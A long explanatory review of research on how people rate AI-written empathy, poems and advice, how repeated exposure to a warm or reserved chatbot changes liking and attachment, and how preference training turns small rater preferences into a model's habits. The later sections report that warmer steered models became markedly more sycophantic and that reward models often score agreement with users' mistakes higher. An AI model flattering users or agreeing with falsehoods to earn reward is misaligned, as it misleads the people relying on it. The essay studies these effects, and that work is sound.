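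Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated the conversation much higher than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction. Among people who had wanted a human, ratings of empathy, enjoyment and the wish to continue were about the same with either partner. But satisfaction was still about half a point higher with the AI, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

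Another AI model scored the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people took the messages. This doesn't show that letting people choose makes them like AI support more, because Shi and colleagues couldn't assign preferences at random, and people who want to talk to an AI probably differ from others in many ways. But the result suggests that an average lead for AI can combine a large lead among people who want AI support with little or no lead among everyone else.

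In these experiments and an earlier survey that asked the same question, between 63% and 76% of people chose the AI, nearly the reverse of Wenger and colleagues' result. The people who chose AI expected it to be far less judgmental than a human and almost as supportive. Those who chose a human expected much more emotional support from a human than from AI, and thought the two would be equally judgmental.

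Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about being judged in a live conversation than when they receive a single written reply. The human they could talk to was also a stranger, another paid participant told to be supportive. Someone who would rather tell a chatbot than a stranger about a divorce might still prefer to tell a sister, but neither set of experiments offered that choice.

After the conversation, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The paper presents this as evidence that a short conversation with an AI makes people more willing to choose one again.

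The human conversations seem to have caused most of that gap. Based on the number of participants in each group, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had wanted an AI at first, and that share barely changed, ending at 70.1%. Among those assigned to a human, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The two questions weren't worded identically, so this comparison is approximate, but it suggests that five minutes with a friendly stranger moved people toward humans more than five minutes with an AI moved them toward AI. People also found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected.

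Talking to the AI still led people to see it as more supportive, by about a point, including those who had wanted a human. Such beliefs might change people's choices over a longer period, and the same researchers ran a 28-day trial to test this.

### Is marking down AI a prejudice?

It would be a mistake to think less of a text because of its author if all its value were in its words, as is nearly the case for news headlines. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate, even if it was true and a human had written it.

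A reader can partly defend this reaction. If she can't check the story and thinks AI makes more errors than journalists do, the label is evidence that the headline may be wrong. But once she has confirmed the story, the label is no longer a reason to doubt it, and trusting the headline less because of it is prejudice.

Sympathy is different because it is partly about the writer's own feelings. "I was so sad to hear about your father" is true only if the writer was sad. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* argues that an AI's claim to share a feeling is untruthful however well it is phrased, since the AI shares no experience. If that is right, a reader who thinks less of the sentence after learning that an AI wrote it has noticed that it is false. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label matters most for shared feeling and concern, since readers can judge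 understanding by how accurately a text describes someone's situation but can't tell from the text alone whether anyone cares.

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, adds that human empathy is demanding and limited. A friend who spends an evening listening to you can't spend it on anyone else, so the evening shows that you matter to her. An AI gives up nothing comparable, and it would have answered anyone else just as warmly.

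Wenger and colleagues' data complicate this argument. In all four experiments, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. They may have been estimating how hard a person would have to work to write each reply, or they may have overlooked that the AI's replies took no human-like effort. Either way, people can't have been choosing humans simply because human replies look like more work.

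But this result could also support Perry's argument. The more effort people saw in a reply, the higher they rated it, and the link was stronger for human replies in two of the experiments. If people credited the AI with effort that nobody had made, then some of the bias was in the AI's favor and accounts for part of its lead.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply to Perry that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's care for a child has value even if the child doubts that it is real. That seems right, but the example supports Perry's view at least as much. The care has value because the parent really cares. By the same reasoning, an AI that doesn't care is missing something even when the person it comforts is sure that it cares.

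Tagesson and Stenseke also expect attitudes to change, especially if future systems attach themselves to one user and treat that person as more important than anyone else. People might then stop rating AI lower, but that wouldn't show that the lower ratings were a mistake.

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion about medicine, that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". It starts from evidence that patients tell more to doctors who seem attuned to their feelings, are more likely to follow their treatment, and cope better with a cancer diagnosis. It argues that these benefits depend on the patient's feeling that someone is paying attention and worrying about them, and that an AI can't worry about anyone. On this view, patients who know this shouldn't expect the same benefits, and a clinic that hides it is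 deceiving them.

Montemayor and colleagues would accept an AI that helps people reflect on their feelings, much as a journal does, as long as nobody calls it empathy. They fear that health systems short of money would use the word to justify giving patients less time with people.

The weak point in Montemayor and colleagues' argument is the claim that patients lose the benefits when they know an AI is answering. The evidence for it comes from human doctors, so it still needs to be tested with AI. In Yin and colleagues' study, participants who knew the source felt about as heard by an AI as by a person. This doesn't refute the claim, because feeling heard once by a chatbot is very different from finishing a course of treatment, but it does show that the claim isn't obviously true.

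In the best-known defense of AI empathy, *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues set aside whether AI can care and consider only whether its expressions of empathy help people. People run out of empathy and give more of it to members of their own group. A chatbot doesn't get tired, and people sometimes tell a virtual agent things they would hide from a person who might judge them, as many of Shi and colleagues' participants evidently preferred to do.

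Inzlicht and colleagues praise AI empathy but say that users must know they are talking to an AI. They worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will be disappointed by their friends, and that unconditional support could encourage someone to exploit the people close to them. They consider it an open question whether people feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, as Perry argues.

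Inzlicht and colleagues' case is strongest when the alternative is no one at all. A widower with nobody to call may be better off with a chatbot's reply than with none. They could be right that AI comfort is worth having, and Perry could also be right that it isn't the same as being cared about. Which matters more depends on what the person needs. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, which may only have to be helpful, with therapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, where patients may need to feel truly cared for.

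It is reasonable for readers to rate text lower when they learn that an AI wrote it if they want something only a person can give. Judging the same words to be of lower quality only because of who wrote them is prejudice. People probably do some of each. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, readers who gave advice labeled as AI a lower score for shared feeling had a good reason. Their lower scores for the quality of the advice are harder to justify, since they could read all of it.

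### What a blind test can settle

A blind test of empathy can show which reply expresses more understanding and warmth, but not which one a grieving person would rather receive, because that person will usually know, or want to know, who sent it. Tests with truthful labels better predict how people will react, and AI has had a smaller lead in them than in blind tests, or none.

Blind tests can settle more about poems. Readers can enjoy a poem's rhythm and images without knowing who wrote it, so when Porter and Machery's readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by AI, at least some of the difference looks like prejudice. But a reader may also value an elegy because a poet wrote it for a brother who died. If she learns that neither existed, she has lost something real, even though the text is the same. Human poets also write elegies for invented people, so this matters only for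 poems that readers take as testimony. Blind tests also leave out the achievement of writing a poem well, which is part of what people admire in Dickinson.

The source of advice matters mainly as evidence of how good the advice is. Directions that get you to the station are just as useful whoever gave them. In the Wharton experiment, naming the sources made readers somewhat less likely to pick the AI's advice. That was a mistake if the AI's advice would have worked out better, but neither the blind test nor the labeled one measured this.

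A person who gives advice can also be held accountable for it. *Why care resists coding* objects mainly to AI that replaces clinicians in dealing with patients, and is more accepting of AI that assists clinicians who remain accountable for what they tell patients. If a doctor's advice turns out badly, the patient can go back and ask why she gave it, and a medical board can stop her from practicing. A chatbot could give the same advice in the same words without either protection, and a reader in a blind test couldn't take that into account.

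## How preferences change with exposure

Most readers in the studies so far encountered AI writing only once. Someone who uses a chatbot every day encounters the same style hundreds of times, and may come to like it more, like it less, or keep returning to it without much pleasure.

### Habituation, familiarity and wanting

Habituation is a decline in the response to something after repeated exposure to it. A person who moves in beside a railway line wakes at every train in the first week and sleeps through them in the third.

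The mere exposure effect works in the opposite direction. People tend to rate something more favorably if they have encountered it before, even if nothing good came with it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc popularized the idea in 1968. The philosopher Bence Nanay notes in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that the effect can occur even when people saw the thing too briefly to be aware of it.

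Exposure can also affect liking and wanting differently. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually increase and decrease together, because people go back to what they enjoy. But someone can check their phone forty times in an evening and enjoy almost nothing on it. In severe cases, such as gambling or drug addiction, people keep seeking an experience that they enjoy less and less.

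Researchers can't predict from a single rating whether a reader will come to like a chatbot's writing more or less over time. Two readers may both rate its first reply 6 out of 7, and a month later one may have grown fond of its style while the other can hardly bear it.

### Paintings in the lecture room

James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested the mere exposure effect on Impressionist paintings. He matched 66 pairs of pictures, each by the same artist and on a similar subject, and counted how often each picture appeared in books in Cornell's libraries. Adults tended to prefer the more widely published picture of a pair, although they recognized very few of the pictures. Children showed no such preference. Mere exposure could explain this, since children have had less time to come across the pictures. But it may also be that better paintings get into more books and that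 adults have learned to see what is good about them.

Cutting then tried to change the preference. At the start of 21 lectures on perception, he showed students about a dozen pictures for two seconds each, without comment. Over the term they saw the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. When 116 students later chose between the pictures in 51 pairs, they picked the more published one 48% of the time. An earlier class, which hadn't been shown the pictures in lectures, picked it 57% of the time. The two classes took the course two years apart, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, seeing each less published picture for a total of eight seconds over a term seems to have been enough to remove the preference for the more published ones.

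All of Cutting's pictures were by admired painters. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that also included a painter critics despise. It compared paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian, with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, from the University of Leeds, reports that over 100 of the university's students took part. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during their classes, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked every painting.

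Exposure made the students like Kinkade's paintings less. The result for Millais is less clear. The university reports that students liked his paintings more after exposure, but Meskin and colleagues report in their summary only that liking for his paintings didn't fall. They conclude that the effect of exposure depends on how good the art is. Perhaps each viewing gives people another chance to notice what is in a painting, which helps Millais and hurts Kinkade.

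Cutting, in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, replies that one painter can't represent all bad art. He would want to compare at least two good and two bad artists, all from the same period. Kinkade painted more than a century after Millais, so the students may have tired of something in his style that has little to do with quality. Cutting still accepts that exposure may affect preferences for good and bad art differently, and adds that too much exposure can reduce people's liking both in the laboratory and in ordinary life.

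Meskin and colleagues suggest a rough test: a work is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it. While choosing bad art for a follow-up experiment, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan, then dropped him because they had started to like his pictures more. Dropping him makes sense if the test is sound, but it would undermine an experiment meant to check the test. If researchers leave out any supposedly bad art that they come to like more with exposure, people will tend to like the rest less with exposure whether or not the test is sound.

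### The same picture and the same style

Nanay points out that these experiments showed people the same pictures repeatedly. Seeing one landscape by Alfred Sisley five times may make you fonder of that landscape, but it needn't affect how you feel about his others. To test whether people grow fond of a style, researchers would have to show them many Sisleys and then ask about one they had never seen. Nanay knew of no experiment on art that had done this.

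Experiments with simpler material suggest that liking for familiar things can extend to new things that resemble them. People who have looked at several faces come to like a blend of those faces that they haven't seen before. Cutting cites a study from 2000 in which people grew to like Chinese characters or polygons after repeated exposure, and also liked new ones of the same kind a little more. Nanay suggests that something similar happened to film critics who grew up watching Antonioni and Bergman in the 1960s and now admire recent directors who compose their shots in the same way. This is only an anecdote, and the critics may instead have good reasons to admire both.

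The distinction matters for AI writing because people usually read many chatbot replies that share a structure, rather than one reply many times. Gueorguieva and colleagues, for example, found a common template in most consoling replies from AI. The painting experiments are therefore better evidence about someone who rereads a favorite poem than about someone who gets advice from a chatbot every day.

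They are also about quick reactions. Nanay notes that Cutting's students mostly took less than a second to say how much they liked a picture, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent an average of two hours in front of a painting before judging it. First impressions and considered judgments are probably related, but repeated exposure could change one more than the other.

### A month with a warm or a reserved chatbot

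*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested exposure to a conversational style rather than a fixed text. People talked to versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and confided more as a conversation went on. The more reserved versions were formal and impersonal.

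Kirk and colleagues made these versions with a steering vector. A language model turns the text it is working on into long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list, added to those to change how the model writes. The researchers trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each contrasting a relationship-seeking reply with one that kept its distance. They used five settings from -1 to +1. Positive settings added the vector and made the model warmer, negative settings subtracted it and made the model more reserved, and 0 left the model unchanged.

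The researchers steered the model to be warm rather than instructing it to be, because users can override instructions. In simulated conversations where a user asked for a different manner halfway through, steered models hardly changed, while instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

Using the vector to make the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% between the coldest and warmest settings the researchers tried, which were slightly more extreme than those in the trial. People who liked the warm versions may have done so partly because those versions agreed with them more.

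The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Each person talked to the same version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or British policy, and gave half of them a version that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

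### How the lead shrank

After every conversation, people in the main trial rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, the warm versions (+0.5 and +1) were 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones (-0.5 and -1). By the twentieth, their lead was only 4 points. There are 19 steps between the first session and the twentieth, so the average changes per session account for the fall:

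| | Change per session | Change over 19 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Warm versions | -0.17 | -3.2 |
| Reserved versions | +0.19 | +3.6 |
| Lead of the warm versions | -0.36 | -6.8 |

Subtracting 6.8 from 11 leaves about 4. Slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the reserved versions, and the rest came from people tiring of the warm ones. Habituation therefore explains only part of the change. The other part looks like the mere-exposure effect, although people may also have learned over the month how to have better conversations with a reserved chatbot.

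The warm versions led by an average of 7.4 points over the whole month, but by 11 points in the first conversation. They were still ahead at the end, so a developer who asked people only about their first conversation would have correctly predicted which versions they would find more engaging, but overestimated the difference.

The size of a lead matters when a developer has to trade one quality against another. Suppose another change to the chatbot, such as a better sense of when to ask a question, made every conversation 9 points more engaging and never wore off. A developer who could make only one of the changes would choose warmth based on first-session ratings, where it adds 11 points, but would choose better-timed questions based on ratings over the month, where warmth adds only 7.4.

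The early preference for emotional conversations also reversed with exposure. In the first session, people found them 2.6 points more engaging than conversations about policy. That lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, so by the twentieth session the emotional conversations were about 1.6 points behind. Over the month, the two kinds of conversation were about equally engaging. People also rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful on average, and that gap widened over time.

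Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the warm and reserved versions at any stage. People seem to have judged the chatbot's pleasantness separately from its usefulness, and only the pleasantness wore off. This matches what Gueorguieva and colleagues expected of readers who keep seeing the same comforting template, but Kirk and colleagues varied warmth and didn't measure how repetitive the replies were.

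Even at the start, people liked the +0.5 warmth setting most and reacted against +1, perhaps because a chatbot that claims to have had a childhood and professes affection is unsettling. To see where ordinary chatbots fall on this scale, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models were warmer, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.28, not far below the most popular one. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, although one might expect memory to keep the conversations fresh.

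If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after about 12 more sessions. But habituation often slows down, and Kirk and colleagues fitted a straight line to four weeks of ratings, so we can't tell from it what would happen after that.

### Wanting the chatbot more

Each week people also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. It averaged 6 points higher on a 100-point scale for the warm versions than for the reserved ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. But people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it as the weeks passed.

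Separation distress rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether. Until then, the question had been about a weekend break. The rise is therefore weak evidence of a growing craving, since people can be sorry to lose something without having wanted more of it in the weeks before.

Other measures also suggested attachment. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions were about 6 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the one-session trial, warmth had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

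The researchers also told people that the servers would shut down and that they could say goodbye in a last conversation or finish at once. Staying took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that around 28% stayed after one session. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials. Warm and reserved versions got similar numbers of goodbyes on average, because the coldest version also got many. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterward.

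Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking (ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was) and wanting (separation distress) had gone up or down over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper says that the 23.0% of participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less showed signs of dependency. That is a strong claim, since the figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who discussed tax or transport with a cold chatbot. It also reflects only the direction of each change, so a tiny drop in liking counts the same as a large one.

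The table shows that liking fell for about 41% of people and wanting rose for about 68%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would have had both, but only 23.0% did. So liking and wanting tended to move together, as they usually do.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that warmth can cause this pattern. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a reserved one, about one more showed it. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a reserved one. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and people who discussed policy with a reserved one, the figures were roughly 27% and 18%. Companion apps combine warmth with personal conversation, so the second comparison is more relevant to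 them.

This attachment didn't make people measurably better off. At the end of the month, the warm and reserved groups had practically the same emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being). The estimated difference was zero, and the margin of error excluded differences larger than 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health (loneliness and contact with others) didn't clearly differ either. The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

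People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. But they did no worse than people who had only one session, so the conversations may have taken up time without doing harm. The second comparison is less reliable because the two groups came from trials that recruited separately.

By the end of the month, people with warm versions of the chatbot placed it about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although people on average still saw it as more of a tool. They also became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, a change that didn't appear after a single session. Someone who sees a chatbot as a friend may well feel sad to lose it, even if they no longer enjoy its jokes as much.

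Kirk and colleagues also set the schedule and paid people to keep to it. Outside an experiment, people can use a chatbot as much or as little as they like. The trial kept exposure roughly equal, which makes its comparisons cleaner, but it couldn't show whether wanting a chatbot more leads people to use it more. Llama 3.1 was also well behind the leading models by the time of the trial, and people might take longer to tire of a more inventive model.

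### Whom people would turn to after 28 days

Shi and colleagues, whose study of five-minute conversations was discussed earlier, also worked with OpenAI on a longer study. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one.

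Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Nearly all of the change was among people who had talked about personal topics or whatever they liked:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
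| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The tendency to choose a human fell clearly more in the personal group than in the non-personal group. The drop in the open-ended group was small enough to be due to chance.

Because people could tick several answers, one share can change without the other changing. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 7.5% of people chose both at the start and at least 8.4% at the end. Some people who began choosing the chatbot may have kept choosing humans too. Even in the personal group, far more people still chose a human than chose AI.

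What people talked about seems to have mattered. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the result, because the non-personal group also used ChatGPT for a month and became no more willing to confide in it. In an analysis of the conversations, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after allowing for their first answer and assigned topic. People who shared more of their problems were also more likely to choose AI. But the validation may not have caused the choice, because someone already warming to confiding in a chatbot will tell it more and so get more validation.

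The groups also differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Dropout may have contributed, since the analysis excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or surveys and kept only 39% of the 2,539 who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but that can't fully correct for differences in who stayed.

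However, the uneven start doesn't explain away the result. Groups that differ by chance at first usually become more alike, but these moved further apart. People already open to confiding in AI may still have been the most ready to do more of it, and the personal group may have happened to include more of them.

The answers were also self-reports, and someone who picks "chatbot" on a survey may still call a sister when something goes wrong. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the study can't show how the answers would have changed over the same month without it. It does improve on the five-minute experiments in that "a human" could mean a friend or a partner as well as a stranger.

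### How choice can rise while liking falls

Together the two studies suggest that people can enjoy a chatbot less over time and still become more willing to turn to it. This can happen for ordinary reasons, though for a few people it may be addiction.

In an invented case, Marta has never confided in a chatbot and guesses that it would rate about 50 out of 100 for talking about a problem at work. She rates ringing a friend at 60, allowing for the trouble of finding a time. After her first conversation with the chatbot, she gives it 75. After a month its phrases have become predictable, and she gives it 68. Her rating has fallen by 7 points since the first conversation, but she now prefers the chatbot to ringing her friend, which she didn't before she tried it. Her preference changed because the chatbot was better than she expected, not because she developed a craving, and the later drop reversed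 only part of the initial rise.

In Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, five minutes with an AI was enough to make people see it as more supportive than they had expected, which fits the first part of this story. The timing of the measurements fits it too. In both month-long studies, the researchers asked people before the first conversation and again at the end whom or what they would turn to, but Kirk and colleagues could only start measuring liking after the first conversation. Because choice was first measured before the pleasant surprise and liking after it, researchers can find that the same person becomes more likely to choose AI and likes it less, even if that person is still content with it.

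Choice also depends on the alternatives. If Marta doesn't call her friend for a month, the friend may know less about her life, and Marta will have to explain more when she does call. The call might then be worth only 50 to her. She could choose the chatbot more often without liking it any more than before, because calling her friend has become less rewarding. She could also open the chatbot out of habit, without comparing it with anything.

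Kirk and colleagues' evidence does not rule out these explanations. The warm versions still had a 4-point lead at the end of the month, so people who planned to seek more AI companionship after using them may have been acting on what they liked. The extra cases of rising distress and falling enjoyment in the warm groups are harder to explain this way, because the researchers measured both only after the conversations had started. Those cases amount to about 4 people in 100, or 9 in 100 when the warm chatbot discussed emotional topics. These shares are small, but they would represent many people if they held for the users of a popular app.

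### Poems and prose over the long run

A month is a short time to tire of a companion, let alone a style of writing, and the studies of literature covered far less time. Porter and Machery's readers spent about ten minutes with ten poems. None of the comparisons of poems and stories described earlier followed readers for months to see whether they still preferred the AI text.

Evidence from other art and poetry is mixed on whether people would tire of AI poems. Kinkade's paintings were easy to like at first, but people liked them less as they saw them more, and the same might happen with ChatGPT's imitations of poets. A reader who enjoys the rhyme in "And felt the world amass" may notice by the third reading that it means nothing, whereas Dickinson's bird eating the worm raw gets funnier. But Richards's students read each poem at least four times over a week, and many of them still preferred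 the chaplain's sentimental verses to Donne. And if the mere exposure effect applies to styles as well as single works, people who read a lot of AI verse could come to feel that regular four-line stanzas are how poems should sound.

Researchers could easily test the effect of rereading by repeating the Leeds experiment with poems, showing students some AI and human poems once and others five times. Testing whether people tire of AI prose in general is harder, because readers who have seen enough of it learn to recognize it. They may then rate it lower because they know an AI wrote it, even if they still like the style. To separate dislike of the style from dislike of AI authorship, researchers would need to show experienced readers text that a person had written in the AI style, and tell them that a person wrote it.

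AI writing also changes while people are getting used to it. Developers replace their models every few months, so a reader who had tired of GPT-4o's habits in 2025 may now be reading a model with different ones. A model used at the start of a two-year study may be replaced before the study ends.

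## How training turns a small preference into a model's habit

Developers train each new model partly on people's judgments of earlier models' answers, and this training can exaggerate people's preferences. If readers slightly prefer replies that open with sympathy, a model trained to please them may open with sympathy almost every time. This follows from the arithmetic of the standard training method, as an example with two styles of answer can show.

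### From votes to rewards

A reward model gives each answer a score, but the people who supply its training data usually say only which of two answers they prefer. To get from votes to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

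The right-hand side is called the logistic function of the gap. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that people prefer A, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted percentages fit the votes as closely as possible. Conversely, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A.

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of author styles, general readers picked the prompted AI passage over the human one 57.4% of the time, which is odds of 1.35 to 1. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score the AI style higher by the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.3.

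The gap would be the same whether every reader slightly preferred the AI style or 57% of readers always chose it and the rest never did. A reward model trained without data on who made each choice can't distinguish between these cases.

### How 57% becomes 95%

The next step is to train the language model to earn high rewards. If reward were all that counted, even a tiny advantage would eventually win completely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this happens even when learning goes perfectly, because the better-scoring outcomes keep gaining on the others. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train for the highest value of

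> average reward − w × distance from the starting model

The distance is a quantity called the KL divergence. For each answer the new model writes, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer is than it was under the starting model, then average over all its answers. The penalty weight, w, sets how much this distance costs. The best possible result has an exact formula:

> new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / w)

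Suppose the starting model uses styles A and B equally often, people prefer A at the 57% rate given above, and w is 0.1. Dividing the reward gap of 0.3 by 0.1 gives 3, and e³ is about 20. The new model therefore writes in style A about 20 times as often as in style B, or 95% of the time.

The table compares that result with three alternatives, counting style B's reward as zero:

| Answers in style A | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
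|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| 57% | 0.172 | 0.001 | 0.171 |
| 95% | 0.285 | 0.050 | 0.235 |
| 100% | 0.299 | 0.069 | 0.230 |

Matching the voters' own split (second row) would lower the penalty by 0.049 compared with 95%, but it would lower the reward by 0.113. Going from 95% to 100% raises the penalty slightly more than the reward. The best compromise is 95%, because the objective rewards high scores and includes nothing that would make the model's answers follow the proportions of the vote.

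How often the model uses style A depends heavily on the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, it would use style A 57% of the time, as often as people prefer it. Lowering the weight to 0.5 raises that share to 65%, 0.2 raises it to 82% and 0.05 raises it to 99.7%. The share also depends on the starting point: if only one answer in ten was in style A at first, a weight of 0.1 would raise it to 69% instead of 95%.

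Style B never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with this kind of penalty, the trained model still has some chance of producing anything the starting model could. But someone who asks one question has only a 5% chance of seeing style B, and may not know that the model can write that way.

The simpler method described earlier, in which the model writes several answers and the user gets the one with the highest score, can have the same effect. If every answer in style A scores higher than every answer in style B, the user gets style B only when all the drafts are in it. With four drafts, each equally likely to be in either style, that happens once in 16 times, so the user gets style A 94% of the time. In this case, a 51% preference for style A would give the same result as a larger one. In practice, answers also differ in other ways that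 affect their scores, so a large difference in substance would often outweigh a small difference in style.

These figures describe an ideal that real training only approximates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and note that it leaves out two limits. Real reward models learn from a limited number of votes, and developers have limited computing power to train the language model against them. The weight of 0.1 is also only an example. The calculation shows the direction of training's effect and how strong it can be, but it doesn't predict the habits of any particular chatbot.

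### From one habit to a house style

People might slightly prefer many features of a reply, such as restating the person's problem, saying their feelings are normal, and giving advice. Suppose each of these three appears in half of the starting model's replies, independently of the others, and people prefer a reply with any one of them the same 57% of the time. At first, one reply in eight has all three. After training with a weight of 0.1, each feature appears in 95% of replies and all three appear together in 86%, so most replies follow the same template even though nobody voted for one.

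Gueorguieva and colleagues found that when models wrote consoling replies, they favored the same tactics as human writers but used the common ones in almost every reply. This is what one would expect if training had made ordinary habits nearly universal. But the researchers didn't compare the models with versions from before any training on human feedback, so the pattern could also have come from the example answers that developers use in an earlier stage of training.

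The method also can't capture a wish for variety. A user might want only about half the replies she gets to say that her feelings are normal, yet still pick the validating reply in every pair. The reward model would then learn to score validating replies higher every time.

### Who casts the votes

Chakrabarty and colleagues had two groups of readers judge the same passages. Experts trained in creative writing picked the prompted AI passage about 27% of the time, while general readers picked it 57% of the time. Because the groups disagreed, the results can show what happens when a developer pools votes from different kinds of judges.

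If a reward model learns from all the votes together, the result depends on how many come from experts. The pooled vote favors the AI passage unless experts cast about a quarter of the votes. The last column applies the formula from above, again with equally common styles and a penalty weight of 0.1:

| Expert share of votes | Pooled vote for the AI passage | AI style after training |
|---|---|---|
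| 0% | 57% | 95% |
| 14% | 53% | 78% |
| 24% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 42% | 4% |
| 100% | 27% | under 0.01% |

The second row uses the study's own mix of three experts and 19 general readers for each pair. Raising the experts' share to half would cut the AI style from 78% of answers to 4%. A developer might choose the panel mainly on cost, since experts charge more, without realizing that the choice would largely determine how the model writes. The half-expert panel would also serve general readers badly, because the style they pick more than half the time would almost vanish.

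This is only an illustration, since annotators in real training mostly compare AI answers with each other. The percentages average over many different passages, and "AI style" isn't a single feature with a single reward. But pooling works the same way for any feature on which groups of annotators disagree, such as how many stock phrases a story contains.

Developers can't solve the problem just by measuring how often their annotators agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so they would agree with one another and pass the check. Filtering for agreement can also change whose taste the model learns. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance, so a strict filter would have removed mostly their votes.

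### When people prefer to be agreed with

Sycophancy is a more serious case than style, because the answer people prefer may be false. Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models.

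On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward model gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more likely to correct the user on the rest. Selecting for high scores can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

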